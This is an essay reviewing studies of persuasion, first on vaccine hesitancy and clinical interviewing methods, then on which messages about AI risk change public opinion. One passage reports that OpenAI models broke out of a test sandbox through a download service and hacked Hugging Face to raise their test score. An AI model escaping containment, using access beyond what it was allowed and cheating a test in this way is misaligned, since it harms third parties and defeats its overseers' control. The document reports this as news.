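In *Jab my arm, not my morality*, Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2022) asked 832 unvaccinated Americans in June 2021 whether they agreed with statements such as "Vaccinated people morally judge unvaccinated people". Those who felt more judged were more determined to refuse the vaccine, even after the researchers accounted for 17 other factors, including politics and trust in doctors. This was the fifth strongest predictor of refusal, though much weaker than doubts about the vaccine's safety. Feeling judged didn't predict whether people were open to getting vaccinated one day.

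This survey can't show that blame causes refusal. People who announce that they will never take a vaccine probably attract more criticism than those who quietly put it off. One of the four statements was that vaccinated people are self-righteous, and someone might agree with that because they dislike vaccinated people, not because they feel judged. Rosenfeld and Tomiyama had also planned to treat refusal and openness as a single measure, and separated them only after looking at the data. The relationship was weaker on the original measure, but still statistically significant.

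Some unvaccinated people say that pressure put them off vaccination. *If it wasn't forced upon me*, based on interviews in a California county, takes its title from a participant who went on to say "I would have given it a second thought." The paper also reports that participants found both public health messages and restrictions stigmatizing. But people can't easily know what they would have done without the pressure, and blaming it may be more comfortable than admitting to fear.

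Some researchers defend moral pressure. *Vaccination as a social contract*, a 2020 paper co-written by Cornelia Betsch, argues that getting vaccinated is morally right and that campaigns should use this. Bor and colleagues accept that such appeals may increase vaccination but worry that they also encourage prejudice, which could deepen the mistrust that led people to refuse. Researchers who studied vaccination arguments in eight countries suggest in Asia Research News' *The price of persuasion* that penalties, though controversial, may cause less resentment between people than moral blame, because they address complaints about fairness.

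*Moralization and Mismoralization in Public Health* (Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik, 2022) describes how health campaigns began to treat tuberculosis as a moral failing after scientists discovered in the 1880s that it was contagious. The campaigns blamed women for poor housekeeping, and poor people for an illness that their living conditions made much more likely. In some countries, stigma still discourages people from seeking treatment. Kraaijeveld and Jamrozik argue that society made a similar mistake about COVID-19 vaccination, though someone who thinks that refusing a vaccine endangers others will see it as a moral question.

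### Motivational interviewing

Clinicians first developed motivational interviewing to treat substance abuse. It assumes that people are more likely to change for reasons of their own than for someone else's. Fasce, Mustață and colleagues (2025), in *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing*, describe a version for vaccination with four steps:

1. *Engage.* The doctor makes it clear that the patient can talk about vaccines without being judged.
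2. *Understand.* The doctor asks open questions, repeats back what the patient has said and finds out what matters most to them.
3. *Offer information.* The doctor asks for permission to share some facts, gives the ones that address the patient's concern, and asks what the patient makes of them.
4. *Clarify and accept.* The doctor confirms that the decision belongs to the patient.

Throughout the conversation, the doctor listens for anything the patient says in favour of vaccination and encourages them to say more about it. For instance, a mother may be unsure about giving her daughter the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. If she mentions that her aunt died of that cancer, the doctor asks about the aunt. The doctor can offer facts but doesn't set out to refute the mother's mistakes.

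### The empathetic refutational interview

Health workers told researchers that they also wanted help with answering misinformation. The empathetic refutational interview keeps the questions and the sympathy but adds a correction. It relies on the idea of an *attitude root*, the underlying fear, value or identity that makes someone want to reject a claim. Two patients may both say that a vaccine is unnecessary, one because she distrusts drug companies and the other because she has religious objections. The same answer is unlikely to satisfy both. The interview also has four steps:

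1. *Elicit concerns.* The doctor asks open questions and listens for the attitude root.
2. *Affirm.* The doctor acknowledges whatever is true or understandable in the patient's view, without endorsing the error.
3. *Refute.* The doctor explains why the claim is wrong and offers another explanation that doesn't attack the root.
4. *Inform.* The doctor gives the relevant facts about the vaccine.

Suppose the mother says her 13-year-old daughter doesn't need the HPV vaccine because the girl isn't having sex. The doctor asks more and learns that the mother dislikes giving children medicine they don't need. The doctor can sincerely agree with this rule. Her mistake is about timing. The vaccine prevents infection but can't cure it, so it works best before a girl is exposed to the virus. This correction gives the mother a reason to vaccinate that fits her own rule. If her real worry had been that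 the vaccine would encourage her daughter to have sex, the doctor would have needed a different answer.

Dawn Holford and colleagues tested the steps in four online experiments with 2,545 people, most of them opposed to vaccination or undecided (*The Empathetic Refutational Interview to tackle vaccine misconceptions*, 2024). Hesitant participants found a doctor's reply more compelling, and trusted the doctor more, when the reply was empathetic than when it only refuted the claim. But they were judging a simulated conversation rather than talking with their own doctor.

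### A field test in Romania

Fasce and colleagues then tried both methods on real patients in Romania, where only 6% of eligible girls had received the HPV vaccine by 2023. Of the 30 family doctors who took part, ten had six hours of training in the refutational interview, ten had six hours in motivational interviewing, and ten had no training. Between February and May 2024, the doctors talked with 334 patients who were hesitant about an HPV or flu vaccine. Nurses gave the patients questionnaires before and after the conversation.

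Willingness to get vaccinated rose by 1.79 points among patients of doctors trained in the refutational interview, 1.26 points among patients of doctors trained in motivational interviewing, and 0.43 points among patients of untrained doctors. These figures overstate the training's effect because the groups differed in willingness at the start. Patients in the refutational group were the least willing, so they had the most room to improve. People with unusually low scores also tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without any intervention. The researchers therefore adjusted for patients' initial scores and for differences between individual doctors.

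| Result | Refutational interview | Motivational interviewing | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 105 | 127 | 102 |
| Willingness before the conversation | 4.20 | 5.00 | 5.39 |
| Unadjusted gain in willingness | 1.79 | 1.26 | 0.43 |
| Willingness afterwards, adjusted | 6.24 | 6.06 | 5.46 |
| *p* value for willingness, against no training | 0.023 | 0.070 | |
| Appointments booked, against no training | +28% | +34% | |
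| *p* value for appointments, against no training | 0.064 | 0.031 | |

After the adjustment, only the refutational interview significantly increased willingness, only motivational interviewing significantly increased appointments, and neither significantly improved patients' general attitudes to vaccines. The differences between the two methods are small and could be chance, so they aren't good evidence that one changes minds and the other changes behaviour. Both seem to have done better than no training.

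The doctors also chose their own groups, based on which day they were free for training. They chose before learning what the training would cover, so keen doctors probably didn't all pick the same method. But those willing to give up a weekend day may have differed from those who weren't. The researchers counted booked appointments, not vaccinations, and didn't follow the patients long enough to see whether the change lasted.

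Half of the untrained doctors' patients also booked an appointment, which is a lot for people who had been hesitant. Several of these doctors said they talked with patients for longer than usual and that patients enjoyed being heard. Some of the benefit of both methods may therefore come from an unhurried conversation with a doctor who listens. To test that, researchers would need another group of patients who had only a routine appointment.

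Shorter training may not be enough. Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, randomly assigned 61 British health workers, nearly all nurses, to a one-hour module on the refutational interview or an ordinary communication module. Confidence in discussing vaccines rose by similar amounts in both groups. The study didn't measure effects on their patients.

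### Checking a guess about motive

A doctor looking for an attitude root, the fear or loyalty behind a patient's belief, is doing something close to psychologizing. But the doctor asks the patient, who can say that the guess is wrong, and uses the answer to choose a reply. The reply still has to address the claim. In the AI debate, writers usually diagnose people they haven't spoken to and often stop at the diagnosis.

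Asking patients about their concerns matters because doctors' guesses are often wrong. One of the Romanian doctors trained in the refutational interview said that patients are usually upset by something other than what doctors expect. Stephan Lewandowsky, one of the researchers behind the interview, also helped to classify bloggers' criticisms as signs of conspiratorial thinking in *Recursive fury*. Patients can correct a doctor's wrong guess right away during the interview, but the bloggers learned of the classification from a journal.

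The patient's own explanation may also be wrong, because people are poor at noticing their own biases. But the doctor doesn't need a perfect account of the patient's mind. If an answer about side effects doesn't help, the doctor can ask another question and try something else.

The people running a mass campaign can't do this, because they have to guess what a whole group cares about. *Republican Pushback on Patriotism-Linked COVID-19 Vaccine Messages* describes an experiment with 3,058 Republicans that tested whether appealing to patriotism would reduce their resistance to the vaccines. The appeal met with pushback instead. Some Republicans may have resented the assumption that it would persuade them.

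Learning the method doesn't guarantee that a doctor will respect patients. Some doctors in the Romanian trial compared both kinds of interview to sales techniques, or to ways to "manipulate" patients in the right direction. One doctor who had learned the refutational interview was still irritated by young people who wanted to think about vaccination, and asked what they could be thinking about when they knew nothing.

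### Affirmation without an answer

*Self-affirmation* is another way to make people less defensive. People write about a value that matters to them, such as religion or humour, before they read something unwelcome. The theory is that this makes them feel secure enough to consider the information instead of treating it as an attack. Self-affirmation has helped smokers and people with poor diets accept health warnings.

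In *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (2017), Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues tested self-affirmation on 585 American parents. Some wrote about their most important value, and others wrote about why their least important value might matter to somebody else. Half of each group then read evidence that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine doesn't cause autism, while the other half read about feeding birds.

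Among parents who were hostile to vaccines, self-affirmation had no effect on those who read the evidence. Those who read about birds instead were less willing to vaccinate a future child if they had first affirmed their values. Perhaps the exercise made them more secure in their opinion. But there were only 38 hostile parents, about ten in each group. In a second study of 576 parents, 41 of them hostile, self-affirmation didn't clearly reduce willingness to vaccinate, though it did strengthen hostile parents' belief that the vaccine had serious side effects. Reavis and colleagues call this weak evidence of harm, and it is somewhat better evidence that the exercise doesn't help.

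The failure doesn't count much against the refutational interview, because writing about humour doesn't address a fear of autism. In the interview, the doctor affirms the particular concern behind the patient's objection and then answers it. No experiment has compared the two methods directly.

### What a doctor has that a debater lacks

A patient can change her mind in a consulting room without anyone else finding out. A well-known AI skeptic who did so on X would have to explain it to thousands of followers, some of whom would call it a betrayal. The person arguing with the skeptic also has an audience, and may lose allies by conceding a point. Public rebuttals of vaccine opponents can persuade the audience even when they don't win over the opponent.

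Patients also usually have some trust in their doctor, who has treated them before and will probably see them again. Hardly anyone in the AI debate has that kind of relationship with the other side. If a researcher at Anthropic told a skeptic that it was reasonable to distrust technology companies, the skeptic might well see this as a public relations technique.

The refutational interview also depends on knowing which person is mistaken. Doctors can correct a claim that a vaccine causes autism because researchers have tested that claim and found no link. Experts don't agree on whether AI will cause human extinction, so a worried researcher and a skeptic could each follow the four steps and treat the other as the patient. They could still correct narrower errors, such as a false statement about what happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

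Asking and listening don't require a consensus. But two sides can come to understand each other this way and still disagree, as happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

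## Which messages about AI risk have changed minds

Researchers have tested fewer messages about AI than about vaccines or climate change, and mostly with weaker methods. Several of the tests had no control group, and advocates of stricter AI rules ran some of them. Other tests asked which message people preferred rather than whether it changed their minds. The results still agree in places. An account of something that had already happened did better than warnings from authorities, and people new to the subject changed their views more than people who knew it well.

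### An escaped model and three chief executives

In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened to scripts about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that begins with concerns people already have, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. The script then introduces catastrophic risks and ends with proposals for regulation.

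In the first round, the script supported the part about catastrophic risk with warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced these warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports that the new version persuaded both groups. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

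OpenAI had disclosed the attack on 21 July. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had put them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program, but let them use an internal service for downloading approved software. The models found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have material related to the test. Over a weekend they broke into its systems and took information that helped them get a higher score.

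The immediate damage was limited, and the models were cheating on a test, not trying to seize power. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed because of the download service. A focus group that also heard Khlaaf's explanation might have blamed OpenAI's security more and AI itself less.

Conservatives had a sensible reason to treat the two messages differently. Listeners will discount a chief executive's warning if they think he gains from giving it, and in September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The attack, however, had actually happened, and OpenAI's account of it was embarrassing for the company. State laws in California and New York didn't require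 OpenAI to disclose the attack, because they cover only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face had announced the break-in five days earlier, though, so the story might have come out anyway. None of this explains why liberals found the executives fairly convincing.

Engagious doesn't name a sponsor, give the number of participants or describe a control group. The second script also added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Participants who used AI hadn't thought it was making *them* dumber. Any of these changes could have helped.

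Participants in the first round supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a "kill switch" for emergencies. A campaigner who only wants those policies may therefore not need to convince people that AI could cause extinction. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China.

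Engagious also tested an optimistic script and found it weak. Participants didn't believe its promises about health, food production and the economy. But the firm's main aim was to find a good case for safety rules, and a script written by supporters of faster development might have done better.

### Arguments on paper

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts ran an informal poll of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in its main round. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the chance again. Ten were about the danger, and the eleventh was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

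In the main round, 65% of participants gave the same estimate both times, 20% (roughly 100 people) raised it and 15% (roughly 75) lowered it. The difference between the last two groups could plausibly be due to chance. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Some of the movement was noise, because many people answered with a slider and couldn't easily select the same number twice.

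The dummy argument was among the worst at raising estimates, but it had the third-highest rating for being "compelling". Some people may have meant that it was a compelling argument about music, but the result is still a reason for caution about studies that rely on such ratings.

The argument from expert opinion did worst of all, perhaps because the estimate it cited was low. Participants read that experts put the danger at around 5%, but the median participant had started at 11%. Anyone above 5% who trusted the experts *should* have lowered their estimate. This explanation is simpler than supposing that participants reacted to the experts as conservatives did to the three executives. A version that quoted Geoffrey Hinton might have had the opposite effect.

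The arguments that did best were about familiar human failings, such as people misusing powerful tools or events moving too fast to manage. Arguments about AI as a rival species or an agent with its own goals did less well. The ranking is rough because each argument had only about 45 readers, but it fits a Quinnipiac University poll taken two years later. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Americans chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

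AI Impacts had also run a first round with 40 people, in which each argument came with counterarguments. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. In later rounds without the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The first round was very small, but it suggests that a message that persuades people on its own may not do so in a debate where the other side can answer.

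### A longer reading

A longer text had a clearer effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects how the public sees it. They surveyed 815 Americans before and after they read about AI. Most participants read neutral articles with or without such language. A "Doomsday" group of 97 people instead read excerpts from three published articles about the dangers of AI, one of which said that AI's power might soon rival that of nuclear weapons.

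The Doomsday group came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change in opinion versus no change. These favoured a change by about 147,000 to 1 for the effect on society and 37 to 1 for safety testing. The evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility readers assigned to users and developers when AI causes harm. The result was inconclusive for the question closest to extinction, which asked whether humans might lose control of AI.

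The finding about AI's effect on society is the most reliable of these. For safety testing and loss of control, the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading so that people wouldn't just repeat their answers. But if the second set happened to prompt gloomier answers, the articles would seem to have changed people's minds even if they hadn't. Hou and colleagues also compared these readers only with their own earlier answers and didn't contact them again. However, public research agencies in the United States and South Korea funded the study, so it is one of the few tests of AI messages not backed by a campaigner.

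In the study by Hou and colleagues, describing AI in human terms made little difference to most answers. Techdirt had complained that calling AI agents "rogue" treats software like a person. The word may still be misleading, but the study gives some reason to think that a single article influences readers more through the events it describes than through such language. Hou and colleagues do not rule out that hearing this language for years has an effect.

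### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a Harvard event for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded.

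The average answer rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40–60%) to the next (60–80%). The table shows how the change depended on what people already knew. It leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments.

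| Earlier knowledge of the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't simply catching up with the others. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts could make better use of the counterarguments, such as the claim that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. But only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show a pattern. The others may have kept theirs because they had already heard Soares's case.

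That would also fit the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, in which two months of argument barely changed the views of people who had studied the subject. An argument probably has most of its effect the first time someone hears it. If so, the newcomers' 12 points are a poor guide to how much Soares could change Gary Marcus's mind.

The event had no control group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. The audience had chosen to attend a March evening talk about extinction, and 93% agreed before it began that reducing the risk should be a global priority. Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they weren't convinced. Those who stayed may have felt some pressure to give the answer Soares wanted, although the survey was anonymous.

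### Jobs and children, or extinction?

Some campaigners think they should talk about extinction less. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four random messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

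Messages about jobs came first, those about children second, and those about existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The success of the jobs messages isn't surprising, since Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025.

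But a forced ranking shows only which messages did better than others, since even a person who found all four alarming had to put one last. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't measure anyone's beliefs before and after, or check whether anyone signed a petition. Their focus groups also gave them a reason to doubt the top-ranked message, which was about job loss. People cared a great deal about their jobs but seldom saw losing one as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

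Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the poor performance of the extinction message to the psychology of its audience. They say that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They also suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the subject. They admit that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to AI risk. A simpler explanation is that many people think AI is more likely to take their job than to kill them, and so would rather sign a petition about jobs.

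The researchers work for advocacy and communications organisations, and they want rules that would also guard against catastrophe. They plan to win public support with messages about jobs and children, then steer that support towards measures such as safety testing and independent audits. They published this plan openly, but a critic who already suspects a hidden agenda behind AI safety campaigns could easily quote it.

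The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that opposes attempts to stop states from regulating AI, surveyed almost 6,200 people for *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026). Some were in a national sample and the rest were in samples from six states. The survey showed them statements by five well-known people, in random order and without the names. The table gives the share of voters who agreed with each statement.

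| Who said it | What the statement said | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Senator Josh Hawley | AI works against working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks | The US should cut red tape to help its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen | AI may be civilization's best creation, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

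Another 31% disagreed with Andreessen, so opinion on his statement was about evenly split. Toscano and Stone conclude that Americans respond better to calls for careful stewardship than to sweeping praise of AI. They may be right, but the statements differ in more than their attitude to AI. Hardly anyone opposes moral discernment, and a technology investor could agree with the Pope's sentence without changing any plans. The survey also measured agreement with the statements rather than changes in opinion, and because it hid the speakers' names, it can't show whether the Pope would persuade people better than Andreessen.

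One result in the same survey complicates the advice to avoid talking about loss of control. Toscano and Stone asked when AI companies should face major fines or penalties. Support was almost the same if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide (70%) as if an AI went rogue and shut down a power plant (69%). So loss of control can provoke as strong a reaction as harm to a child, at least when the AI does something specific. People can want to punish a company for a disaster without expecting the disaster to happen, but the Engagious groups also responded to a specific event. Messages about extinction may do badly partly because they are vague about what would happen.

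### Believing in the danger without ranking it

A message can also convince people that AI is dangerous without making them treat it as urgent. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted in May and June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all respondents named AI as one of their top two issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left it out.

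The numbers aren't enough to conclude that people "don't care." People could name only two issues, and someone can fear extinction in the distant future and still put this month's rent first. Others may think that no politician can do anything about it. A few may also have said "likely" without thinking about the question before.

Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and opinion can then change quickly. He compares it to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in 2022. Polls had shown that the decision would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. The poll gives his view some support, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

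### Public concern after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation was an unplanned test of a message about extinction, on a much larger scale than any focus group. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, observes that the views of AI risk that reached the general public included some of the most extreme. This is weak evidence against the argument Trippenbach and colleagues had made ten months earlier, that such views could not hold people's attention for long enough to build a movement. They had also expected striking warnings to attract brief attention, and a widely read post isn't a movement.

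Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck over damp ground. By September, the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, had made people more receptive. Jan Leike's similar post in 2024 reached a much smaller audience, which supports the idea that events mattered more than wording. Lambert also thinks fear attracts attention, but writers could appeal to fear in 2024 too.

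The polls show high concern but little sign of a sudden jump. The best comparisons come from pollsters who asked the same question before and after the resignation. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of 1,277 adults surveyed said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. The margin of error was 3 points, so that rise could easily be chance. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March.

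Many Americans were worried about AI long before Coxon resigned. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, the same share as in 2023. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported in May that 71% held that view. In October, after the uproar, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share at 64%. The last two figures come from different pollsters, so they aren't evidence that concern fell, but they don't show a surge either.

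Concern about extinction may have risen more. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Before the resignation, YouGov had found that 41% were concerned that a technology would end the human race. But Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than a prediction that a technology will kill everyone. Worry about AI ending the human race was also already growing, as YouGov (2025) had recorded an increase since March of that year.

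Most people who were worried did not want to abandon AI. Reuters found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found, as its main result, that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Opinion also differed by party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov ran the survey from 18 to 21 September, a few days after Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. In the earlier YouGov survey about technology ending the human race, the gap between the parties was 9 points. The two questions differ too much to show that Trump widened the gap. But Engagious ran its focus groups before his posts, and conservatives who now associate the warnings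 with Democrats might be harder to persuade.

These polls can't show whether the month's accusations had any effect, because Coxon's warning, the charges of hype and the replies to them reached the public at the same time. None of the AI message tests described here was designed to compare words such as "doomer" or "AI denier" with milder ones.

### People who changed their minds in public

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

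This change is about timing, and someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 can still think that people will be able to manage it. But beliefs about timing affect how urgent the danger seems. Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was also about timing.

News can also make people less worried. Some concerned participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project said they became less worried because of the growing attention to AI, not because of the skeptics they had spent two months talking to. But people may find it easier to credit events than to admit that an opponent persuaded them.
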